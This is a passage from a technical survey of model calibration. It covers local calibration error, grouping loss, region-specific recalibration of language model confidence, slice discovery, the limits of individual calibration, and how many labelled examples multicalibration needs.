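| B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The calibration error over all the answers is zero, but the LCE is 0.10 everywhere, as long as the neighbourhoods don't cross the border between the regions.

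Luo and colleagues tested an image classifier on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories. In the confidence bin with the lowest error, average confidence and accuracy differed by 0.6 points, while the LCE averaged 4.1 points. Some of the difference is probably noise, because LCE uses an absolute value, as ECE does. If each neighbourhood had the weight of 100 photographs and accuracy was 80%, chance alone would produce an average LCE of about 3 points.

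They also recalibrated each confidence score by replacing it with the weighted accuracy of similar inputs in the same bin. In one test, they recalibrated predictions of which American neighbourhoods have above-average crime, then grouped the neighbourhoods by their largest racial group. The error in the worst bin of the worst group fell from 0.59 to 0.35, although the method did not use the groups. Fitting a separate temperature for each group only reduced it to 0.42. The test set had just 500 neighbourhoods, so some of these bins must have been very small and their errors partly due to chance.

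### Grouping loss

The Brier score offers another way to measure hidden differences. Besides calibration error, it includes the variance in outcomes among answers with the same confidence. In 2015, Meelis Kull and Peter Flach split this variance in two. Let Q be an input's true success rate and C the average of Q among all inputs with the same confidence S. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

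Grouping loss is the part of the Brier score caused by giving the same confidence to inputs with different success rates. In the example with two regions, calibration loss is 0, grouping loss is 0.01 and irreducible loss is 0.20, which adds up to a Brier score of 0.21. A better forecaster could remove only the grouping loss.

Grouping loss can't be calculated directly because Q can't be observed. *Beyond Calibration* (2022, by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, not the 2026 paper with the same short title) showed how to estimate a lower limit for it. The method divides the inputs in each confidence bin into regions and measures how much accuracy varies between them. It doesn't measure variation within a region, so the true loss may be higher.

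Two corrections keep chance from inflating the estimate. First, a decision tree chooses the regions on one part of the data, and the researchers measure accuracy in those regions on the rest. Second, they subtract the variation that sampling error alone would produce. For a bin with n answers and accuracy c, divided into regions with n_j answers and accuracy a_j, the estimate is

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(a_j-c)^2 \;-\; \left[\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{a_j(1-a_j)}{n_j-1} - \frac{c(1-c)}{n-1}\right].$$

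If each region in the example has 50 test answers and the observed accuracies are 60% and 80%, the first term is 0.010 and the correction is 0.002, so the estimate is 0.008. A further correction removes variation caused by putting slightly different confidence scores into one bin.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. They found little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics that were absent from its training data, but not on the five it was trained on. Hidden miscalibrated regions may therefore be more of a problem with unfamiliar inputs. Recalibration with a single curve did not remove the loss, because it changes equal confidence scores by the same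 amount.

### Grouping loss in language models

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models. They used the YAGO knowledge base to create roughly 10,000 questions each on people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. They measured the model's confidence either by the probability it stated or by the consistency of its repeated answers.

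Mistral 7B's consistency score was close to calibrated overall on questions about birth years, but its calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for Indians and Chinese people. Chen and colleagues also divided the questions without using such labels, by applying a decision tree to the model's internal representation of each question. This produced eight regions with different rates of correct answers. Some of these regions were underconfident, which had not been visible in the groups based on popularity, nationality and gender.

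They then fitted a separate isotonic curve in each region, a procedure they call reconfidencing. The table gives results for the composer questions. The published scores add the errors for "right" and "wrong", which doubles them, so the figures here are half the published values.

| Model and type of confidence | Brier, untreated | Brier, one curve | Brier, curve per region | Grouping loss, one curve | Grouping loss, curve per region |
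|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, stated | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA 7B, stated | 0.434 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| LLaMA 7B, consistency | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, consistency | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

A grouping loss of 0.046 means that success rates among answers with the same confidence typically differed from their average by at least 21 percentage points, the square root of 0.046. Separate curves removed most of this variation. They also gave a lower Brier score than a single curve in all 17 combinations of model, confidence score and question type, but the gain was often small and never exceeded 0.005 on the founder questions. As with multicalibration in question answering, the single curve had already produced most of the improvement.

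The method's advantage also depended on the type of question. It held on two existing sets of factual questions but disappeared on two that call for longer, open-ended answers.

### Estimating the error at every input

A decision tree assigns one correction curve to everything inside a region. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead estimate the average error around each input and keep its sign. They call this quantity the miscalibration field:

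$$\delta(x) = P(\text{correct}\mid x) - \text{confidence}(x).$$

A positive value means underconfidence and a negative value means overconfidence. For a single labelled answer, the observed error, or residual, is r_i = o_i − c_i. At 70% confidence it is +0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one, whatever the true success rate. The method averages the residuals of nearby answers:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}, \qquad K(x,x_i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

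Here φ turns an input into a point in space, and σ is the bandwidth. The formula resembles LCE without the absolute value and confidence bins. The main difference is where φ comes from. Luo and colleagues used features a network had learned for another purpose, so inputs with similar content tend to be close together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to place inputs close together if they have similar calibration errors.

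The network is trained to maximise the average of δ̂². In the earlier example of a model with 70% confidence in everything, the average residual is +0.2 for history questions and −0.2 for mathematics questions. If the network mixes the subjects in every neighbourhood, the residuals cancel and the objective is 0. If it separates them, every neighbourhood has an average residual of +0.2 or −0.2 and the objective is 0.04. Training therefore favours separating the subjects, even without subject labels.

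The network can score highly on this objective by memorising which answers happened to be right. If it isolates every answer from all the others, δ̂ is just the answer's own residual. In the example, 70% of the residuals are +0.3 and 30% are −0.7, so the objective is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is five times the score for finding the real pattern.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty for neighbourhoods that are too small. If m_i is the sum of the weights K around input i, the network minimises

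$$-\frac1n\sum_i \hat\delta(x_i)^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_i \bigl[\max(0,\,20-m_i)\bigr]^2.$$

The penalty doesn't apply to an input whose neighbours have a combined weight of at least 20, equivalent to 20 inputs at the same point. The researchers choose σ and the penalty strength λ by adding δ̂ to the model's confidence on separate validation data and picking the values that give the lowest Brier score.

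### Tests with a known answer

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first used artificial data, where they knew the true field. They generated 10,000 points in three clusters. The model was calibrated on one, overconfident on another and underconfident on the third. Where it gave 50%, for example, the true rates in these clusters were 50%, 27% and 73%, respectively. The model looked nearly calibrated in the pooled reliability diagram, but the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one on held-out points.

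They then let the error rise and fall smoothly across the space. The method still worked well unless the error was small and changed direction quickly. A simpler approach, training a network to predict each residual directly, failed whenever the error changed direction quickly, even when the error was large.

When the pattern was weak, with an error of never more than about 5 points, the validation data also sometimes led to a poor choice of settings. In two of the five tests at this strength, the chosen settings gave correlations 0.41 and 0.56 below the best available. With larger errors, the shortfall was never more than 0.05. The data also had only two dimensions, far fewer than a language model's representation of a question.

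### Results on four benchmarks

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 pre-trained language models, excluding instruction-tuned ones, on four benchmarks. The models came from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA are multiple-choice tests, the last with medical questions. The fourth benchmark, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of replies to a user, with a human judgment of which is better. The model's score on HH-RLHF is the probability it gives to the first reply being the preferred one, so in an "overconfident" region the model overestimates how often people prefer the first reply.

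For each model and benchmark, they defined an overconfident region, where δ̂ was below −0.05, and an underconfident region, where it was above 0.05. They measured calibration error in each region with a smoothed version of ECE, then subtracted the error for the whole test set from the larger of the two. The table shows how many models had a difference of at least 0.06.

| Benchmark | Models with a gap of 0.06 or more | Largest gap | Model with the largest gap | Share of test data in its region |
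|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 0.132 | Qwen3 8B | 36% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.124 | Llama 3.2 3B | 41% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.084 | Llama 3.2 1B | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.110 | Gemma 3 1B | 0.7% |

Many of the other pairs had gaps near zero, and some models were overconfident by similar amounts everywhere. On HH-RLHF, the gap rose with size among the Qwen models, from 0.083 to 0.132. Among the Llama models, it was 0.106 for the 3-billion-parameter model and close to zero for the smaller and larger ones.

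Most of the regions were large, but their exact size is unclear. In the 18 pairs with large gaps, the worst region contained 41% of the test data on average according to the paper's main text, but the sizes listed in its appendix average only 26%. The smallest listed region, for Gemma 3 1B on MMLU-Pro, would contain about eight questions, too few to assess calibration.

A large gap between a region's calibration error and the overall error doesn't prove that the region was hidden. Suppose a model gives half of its answers 50% confidence and gets 50% of them right, and gives the other half 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right. Calibration error is 0.10 overall and 0.20 in the region made up of the 90% answers, so the gap is 0.10. But an ordinary reliability diagram would show the problem, and isotonic regression would fix it. The method could find such a region because its input, the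 model's internal state, also determines the model's confidence.

The comparison with ordinary recalibration therefore matters more than the gap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adjusted each score up or down according to δ̂, using a formula that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Averaged over the models, this reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without increasing it elsewhere. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall, but they were less consistent within the regions and often worsened calibration on inputs that were already well calibrated. In the worst region, the δ̂ correction's advantage over isotonic regression was greatest where δ̂ varied most between inputs. Isotonic regression should have removed the errors if they had depended only on confidence.

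This comparison somewhat favours the local correction, because δ̂ both defines the regions and corrects the scores inside them. On a more neutral measure, the Brier score over all test questions, the separate curves of Chen and colleagues beat a single curve by 0.0002 to 0.037.

### Regions found by chance

A search over many regions will turn up some that look miscalibrated even when the model is perfectly calibrated. For example, if a model is 75% confident in every answer, each answer has a 75% chance of being correct, and the answers are divided at random into 100 regions of 100, then accuracy in each region has a standard error of 4.3 points. The most extreme region will typically appear to be off by about 12 points. A method that draws its own boundaries chooses among far more than 100 regions.

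The main protection is to measure the regions on new data, where a region that looked miscalibrated only by chance should look normal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained the network on 80% of each dataset, chose the settings on 10% and measured the gaps on the last 10%. When they resampled this test data, the gap stayed above zero in all 18 pairs. Their published intervals for region size are less credible because some have zero width, although resampling even 10,000 questions should move a region's 15% share by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction.

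They also shuffled the training and validation labels for six of the pairs and repeated the whole search, 20 times for each pair. Separately, they retrained the network on the real labels with different random starting values. The table compares the gaps from the real and shuffled labels, and shows how well the fields from different training runs agreed.

| Benchmark and model | Gap, real labels | Gap, shuffled labels | Correlation between runs | Inputs with the same sign |
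|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 14B | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.87 | 79% |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3B | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.84 | 86% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.95 | 86% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 8B | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.96 | 83% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.124 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 91% |
| MedMCQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.81 | 82% |

The real gaps were at least twice as large as the shuffled ones, and the shuffled gaps varied very little between repetitions. This is good evidence that the method found more than noise in these six pairs. The researchers chose those pairs because they already showed moderate or strong variation, so the test doesn't cover the other 42.

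It is less clear why three of the shuffled gaps are well above zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the variation in the shuffled fields to random fluctuations, but shuffling the labels also creates a pattern. If half of the shuffled labels are 1, inputs scored at 90% have an expected residual of −0.4 and those scored at 10% have +0.4. The network can find this pattern by sorting inputs by score. If it did, the shuffled gaps roughly measure how large a gap confidence can produce without any hidden structure. For the two Qwen models, that would be almost half of the real gap.

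The fields agreed well between runs, but their sign changed on up to a fifth of the inputs. Many of these inputs probably had values near zero, where the sign means little. Still, one run isn't enough evidence for a developer to tell a user that a particular question lies in an overconfident region.

### Describing a region in words

A region's miscalibration can be corrected without describing the region, but a developer who wants to collect better training data or warn users needs to know what its questions have in common. The miscalibration field doesn't provide this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that, for Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro, both the overconfident and the underconfident regions contained a mix of subjects. On HH-RLHF, the dataset's division into helpfulness and harmlessness didn't explain the regions either. This supports the case for searching without labels but leaves the cause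 of the errors unknown. The researchers suggest that future work use metadata or typical examples to describe the regions.

Domino, the program that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, does produce descriptions. It belongs to a family of tools for slice discovery, which look for groups of inputs, or slices, where a model makes many mistakes. It works in three steps:

1. It converts each input into an embedding that can be compared directly with embeddings of text.
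2. It clusters the inputs by their embeddings, the model's predictions and the correct labels, so that inputs with similar content and similar errors end up together.
3. It looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches each cluster.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 pairs of dataset and model, each built around a slice on which the model was known to perform poorly. The data were photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named it exactly in 35%.

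Slice discovery also searches for high error rates rather than miscalibration. A tool like Domino would tend to report a group of questions on which a model has 50% accuracy and 50% confidence, even though the model is perfectly calibrated there. It would tend to overlook a group with 95% accuracy and 75% confidence, where the model is underconfident by 20 points. Replacing the error rate with the signed residual would make the tool search for miscalibration, but the resulting regions might be harder to name, since those on MMLU-Pro did not follow subjects.

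Even when a slice seems easy to describe, the description may be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices of photographs on which an object detector had done badly. The slices came from Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot. For comparison, the researchers also showed random selections of the detector's errors. For each set, participants described the kind of photograph on which they thought the detector failed. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them.

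Participants were right more often with the two tools than with randomly chosen errors. But a description that fitted more of the photographs in a slice was not significantly more likely to be correct. For instance, a slice can consist almost entirely of failures in snow even though the detector succeeds on most other snowy photographs, which the tool left out because they were not errors. Participants also often described the same slice differently.

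A developer can run the same check on a miscalibrated region. A description such as "questions about dosage for children" defines an ordinary group, so the developer can collect new questions that fit it and compare confidence with accuracy. If the error persists, the developer can add the group to the collection used for multicalibration. Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on an unchecked description can waste effort and may make the model worse for other groups.

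## How fine calibration can go: individual predictions and the data needed

A model is individually calibrated if its confidence in each answer equals the true probability that the answer is correct. Nobody can verify this from data alone if each input appears only once, however large the dataset is. Calibration within groups is easier to check. In 2026, theorists worked out how the number of labelled examples needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor grows with the precision required. The number rises steeply with greater precision but only slightly as groups are added.

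### One outcome per input

If a model gives an answer with 70% confidence and the answer is right, the true probability could easily have been 70%, but also 40% or 99%. A single outcome rules out only a probability of zero if the answer is right, or one if it is wrong. More questions don't help, because each outcome is evidence about a different probability. Luo and colleagues call the probability of error for a single input impossible "to estimate, or even define" when each input appears only once. The local calibration error avoids this problem by averaging over similar inputs, so it applies to a group of inputs rather than to any one of them.

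Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, studied forecasts of quantities such as crime rates, where the forecaster gives a probability distribution for each input. The forecaster is individually calibrated if, for every input, the outcome falls below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its median half of the time, and so on. They proved that a deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same input, can achieve this only by giving the exact true distribution for every input.

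The theorem covers any test that takes a deterministic forecaster and a finite dataset and returns yes or no. It assumes that each individual input has zero probability of appearing, so inputs don't repeat. If the test has some chance of returning yes, there is another possible state of the world in which the forecaster is badly miscalibrated on almost every input and the test is at least as likely to return yes. No training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would itself serve as a test.

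One way to see this is to imagine drawing an outcome for every input from the original distribution and then fixing it permanently. A dataset without repeats looks the same as before, but every outcome is now certain. Zhao and colleagues measure the error at an input by comparing each percentile r of the forecast with how often the outcome actually falls below it, averaged over all r. If the outcome is certain and lies at percentile c, the error is

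$$\int_0^c r\,dr + \int_c^1 (1-r)\,dr = \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2} \ge \frac14 .$$

This is the level of error that the theorem says no test can reliably detect.

### Randomised forecasts

Individual calibration becomes possible if the forecaster can randomize. For example, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to state a median far above or far below any plausible value. For every input, the outcome would then fall below the stated median exactly half of the time, so the medians would be individually calibrated but useless as predictions.

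The forecasters that Zhao and colleagues trained are more informative. For each input, the forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and tries to produce a distribution with the actual outcome at quantile r. If r is 0.2, the outcome should lie at the 20th percentile. An evaluator can check this with one outcome per input, by comparing r with the percentile where the outcome fell. Zhao and colleagues prove that a forecaster is approximately individually calibrated if r and that percentile are close in nearly all cases. With 1,000 test cases, there is at most a 5% chance that the true share of cases where they are not close exceeds the observed share by more than 4 percentage points.

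The guarantee also covers groups that nobody has specified. If the error is at most ε for all but a fraction δ of inputs, it is at most ε + δ/s in any group that contains a share s > δ of the inputs. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.07 for any group with a fifth of the inputs.

Training for individual calibration makes forecasts less precise. On data about American communities, it widened the forecasts but reduced the error in the worst group containing a fifth of the test data, while ordinary recalibration improved only average calibration. In a simulated loan market, the bank did worse with the randomised forecasts when customers applied at random, but better when customers applied only if they expected to gain from its mistakes.

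Averaging several random forecasts for the same input destroys the property. Zhao and colleagues also consider only continuous outcomes, so their method doesn't directly apply to whether an answer is right or wrong.

### A limit for right-or-wrong outcomes

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers an apparently easier task for outcomes with two possible values. A method only has to give an interval for each new input's probability, and these intervals only have to contain the true probability 95% of the time, on average over datasets and new inputs. But the method must achieve this for every possible distribution of the data.

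Barber proved that if inputs don't repeat, such an interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. This is because two different cases can produce identical data. In the first, every answer has a 70% chance of being right. In the second, 70% of the answers are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong, with no visible pattern. Since the data are identical, the method gives the same intervals in both cases. The intervals must usually contain 0 or 1 to be valid in the second case, so they usually do in the first case too, although the correct value there is always 70%.

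A second theorem gives the smallest possible average length. If the true probability is t for every input and the interval may miss it a fraction α of the time, with α below both t and 1 − t, then

$$\text{average length} \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2\min(t,\,1-t)} .$$

For t = 0.7 and α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05/0.6, or about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not depend on the number of examples, so more data can't make the intervals shorter than this. Barber also constructed a method that approaches the bound when the true probabilities can be learned accurately from enough data.

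Repeated inputs can change this result because they help to tell the two worlds apart: two outcomes for the same question always agree in the second world but agree only 58% of the time in the first. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that the intervals can't shrink to zero if the number of distinct inputs is much larger than the square of the number of examples, but may do so if it is much smaller. The square matters because the number of pairs that could match grows roughly with the square of the number of examples. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a million equally likely ones contains about half a repeated pair on average.

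The other solution is to assume that similar inputs have similar success rates. According to Barber, averaging over nearest neighbours then gives a typical error of about n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of labelled examples and d is the number of dimensions that describe an input. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples, which is 16 times as many for two dimensions and about four million times as many for 20, the number Detommaso and colleagues used for their compressed question embeddings. The intervals may also be wrong if the assumption is false.

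### What a probability means for one question

Language models often give the same reply every time to a question with a fixed answer. The probability that such a reply is right is either 1 or 0, so an individually calibrated model would have to report 100% confidence in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones, and could never report 70%.

If a model's replies to a question vary, its success rate on that question can fall between 0 and 100%. A researcher could ask the question 100 times and find that 70 replies are right. But this figure measures the randomness in the model's replies, while a user with one fixed reply needs to know how often replies of that kind are right.

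A question belongs to many classes, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem. Suppose a nurse asks in Swahili about the dose of a medicine for a child. The model might be right on 85% of medical questions, 65% of medical questions in Swahili and 80% of medical questions about children. The nurse's question belongs to all three classes, so each figure applies to it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But the last two classes overlap and neither contains the other, so his advice doesn't determine which to use if too few labelled questions belong to both.

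One reply is that a probability is always relative to some information. A forecaster who knows only that a question is medical should say 85%, and one who also knows that it is in Swahili should say 65%. Both can be calibrated, since each figure describes a different set of cases, but the second forecaster is more useful. If a fifth of medical questions are in Swahili and the model is right on 90% of the others, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.128 and the second's is 0.118, where lower is better. But this reply doesn't settle how much information to use. The full text of the question is also information, and a forecaster who could use it perfectly would again give a probability of 0 or 1.

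Another reply, outcome indistinguishability, limits how well the information can be used. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2021. In the version that Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, use, a test receives an input, the predicted probability and one outcome. The outcome is either the real one or a simulated one, drawn with the predicted probability. The predictor passes if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones by more than a small margin ε. If X is the input, f(X) the prediction and Y the outcome, this means that

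$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,a(X,f(X))\,(f(X)-Y)\,]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

for every test, where a is a function with values between −1 and 1 that represents the test.

For the model that gives 70% confidence to everything but is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of mathematics questions, a test could label a case "real" whenever it contains a correct history answer. With equal numbers of questions in the two subjects, the test would give that label to 45% of real cases and 35% of simulated ones. Here a is 1 for history and 0 for mathematics, and the left side of the formula is 0.10.

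On this view, a confidence of 70% belongs to a set of predictions that together pass the chosen tests. The set can pass even if every answer is certain to be right or wrong, so the 70% doesn't imply that the single answer has a hidden 70% chance of being right. The choice of reference class still matters, since different probabilities for the same question can pass different collections of tests. Okoroafor (2026) notes in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that multicalibration is equivalent to one form of outcome indistinguishability.

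### How many labels groups require

To estimate an accuracy of p to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

labelled answers. This gives 323 for an accuracy of 70%, 385 for 50% and 139 for 90%.

An audit of 20 non-overlapping groups at ten confidence levels has 200 cells. If accuracy is about 70% in each cell and the labels are spread evenly, the audit needs 200 × 323 = 64,600 labels. Real data are rarely spread so evenly, and filling a cell that contains one answer in 1,000 takes about 323,000 randomly chosen answers. Of 200 separate 95% intervals, about ten will miss the true accuracy by chance. For a 95% chance that all 200 intervals contain the true accuracy, the audit needs about 1,130 labels per cell, or 225,000 in total.

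An audit needs fewer labels when groups overlap, because each label counts in several groups. If every question belonged to five of the 20 groups and the cells still filled evenly, 12,920 labels would be enough to put 323 in each cell.

Adding more groups requires little extra data if the groups are large. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the accuracy estimates for G groups will all be within 5 points of the true values, with at least 95% probability, if each group has at least 200 ln(40G) labels. That is about 1,340 labels per group for 20 groups and 3,500 for a million groups. When groups overlap, the same label can count toward many of them.

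Specifying the values of four out of 20 yes-or-no attributes gives 77,520 possible groups. If each group contained a sixteenth of all cases, about 48,000 labels would be enough to estimate accuracy in every group. Dividing every group into ten equally filled confidence levels would raise the total to about 550,000, mostly because each level would contain only a tenth of its group's cases.

### The cost of learning a multicalibrated predictor

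The 2026 theorems concern learning a predictor rather than checking one. They measure its error in a group by

$$\sum_v \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\,]\,\bigr|,$$

where g is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, the indicator is 1 when the predictor gives the value v, and the sum covers all those values. The multicalibration error is the largest such sum over all the groups. Each sum equals the group's ECE multiplied by its share of the population, so an ECE of 20 points in a group with a tenth of the cases counts as 0.02.

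*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ labelled examples are enough to get this error down to ε for any distribution, and necessary for the hardest ones. This count omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the result allows the number of groups to grow as fast as any fixed power of 1/ε. Plain calibration needs only about 1/ε² examples, because a predictor can give everyone the estimated average. In the same terms, the guarantee for the 2018 algorithm requires about 1/ε⁷.

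The hardest distributions in the proof have about 1/ε kinds of input, with success rates that rise like a staircase. Each step is shifted up or down from a regular staircase by an amount of order ε. The proof uses a small collection of groups that forces any multicalibrated predictor to be close to the true rate on most steps, so building one requires learning which steps are shifted up and which down. Detecting a shift of size ε takes about 1/ε² examples per step, or about 1/ε³ in total.

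The rate falls back to 1/ε² if the number of groups is fixed, because a predictor can then estimate the average separately for every combination of groups. This is practical for three groups, which have at most eight combinations, but not for 20.

The method in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* chooses its predictions partly at random, so two people with identical records could get different scores. Noarov and Roth achieved the same rate with a deterministic predictor. Their method needs about

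$$\frac{1/\varepsilon + \log G}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. If ε is 0.01, the number of groups becomes the larger term only above e^100, or about 10^43, groups, ignoring the hidden factors.

These methods have to list all the groups, which is impossible for a collection such as all small decision trees. Other methods search the collection with an optimisation oracle, a program that takes weighted, labelled examples and returns the group that fits them best. Okoroafor's method accesses the groups only through an oracle and needs about d/ε³ examples, compared with about 1/ε³ + d/ε² for methods that can list the groups. Here d is the collection's VC dimension, which measures how flexibly its groups can divide up the inputs and is at most log₂ G for a finite collection of G groups.

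If d = 1/ε², the oracle method needs about 1/ε⁵ examples and the listing method about 1/ε⁴, so the oracle method needs ten times as many at ε = 0.1. Okoroafor proves that when d is between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε, no method with a reasonable number of oracle calls can do substantially better. Earlier oracle methods needed 1/ε⁷ examples or more.

*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies the combination of multiaccuracy and aggregate calibration, a weaker guarantee than multicalibration. With few groups, the combination takes about 1/ε^2.5 examples for randomised predictors and 1/ε^2.67 for deterministic ones. It therefore needs more examples than multiaccuracy alone, which takes about (log G)/ε², but fewer than multicalibration. Casacuberta and colleagues had described the combination as about as demanding as multiaccuracy alone, which does not hold when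 measured by the number of examples.

Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, studied models that predict several linked features of an outcome, such as the average length of a hospital stay and its variance. Sometimes no model can be multicalibrated for variance alone. If one patient always stays one day and another always stays two, each has a variance of 0, but together their stays have a variance of 1/4, so a model that predicts only the variance can't be calibrated both for each patient and for the two together. Predicting the average as well separates the two patients. For two or more linked features, the number of examples needed is about 1/ε^(k+2), where k is the number of features. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the probability that it is right already determines the variance, so confidence scores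 don't need the extra examples that linked features require.

| Guarantee | Examples needed, with few groups | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Multiaccuracy and aggregate calibration, randomised | 1/ε^2.5 | 5.7 times |
| The same, deterministic | 1/ε^2.67 | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Multicalibration of two linked features | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
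| Multicalibration of three linked features | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |

These rates describe the hardest cases and leave out constants, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many labels a particular project needs. Many real datasets are probably easier.

### What an auditor can certify

An auditor who chooses the groups in advance and labels a random sample of answers can calculate a margin of error for each result. The table gives 95% margins for an accuracy of 70%.

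| Labelled answers | All answers | Group with a tenth of the answers | One of ten equal confidence levels in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 9.0 points | 28 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 2.8 points | 9.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |

With 10,000 labels, the auditor can usually detect average overconfidence of 5 points in the group, but not an error of 5 points at a single confidence level. The margins for single levels would have to be about 1.9 times as wide to cover the true errors in all 200 cells of the earlier example at once. If the auditor finds no significant error, the group may still be miscalibrated, but probably by less than the observed gap plus the margin.

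Searching a large collection for the worst group can also be computationally hard. For a predictor with m possible values, Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² labels are enough to estimate the multicalibration error to within ε. But under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can even approximate the error for some collections. In these cases, training a new multicalibrated predictor can be easier than measuring the error of an existing one.

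The auditor can avoid this problem by using more labels to measure error under swap multicalibration, a stricter condition which uses the worst group at each predicted value separately. With an oracle, the auditor can estimate this swap error quickly, but the estimate needs about md/ε² labels. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary multicalibration error, so a low estimate certifies that both are low.

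*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) limits the search for miscalibration to a finite set of groups, called pockets, which are learned from separate data and fixed before the audit outcomes are examined. Auditors can use the same pockets to compare several models. The method tests only the average error in each pocket, so opposite errors at different confidence levels can cancel. It can also miss errors unrelated to the outcome.

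A result for a group also provides little information about its subgroups. If 70% of a model's answers in a group are correct, its accuracy in a subgroup with half of the group's answers could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. In a subgroup with a tenth of the group's answers, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.
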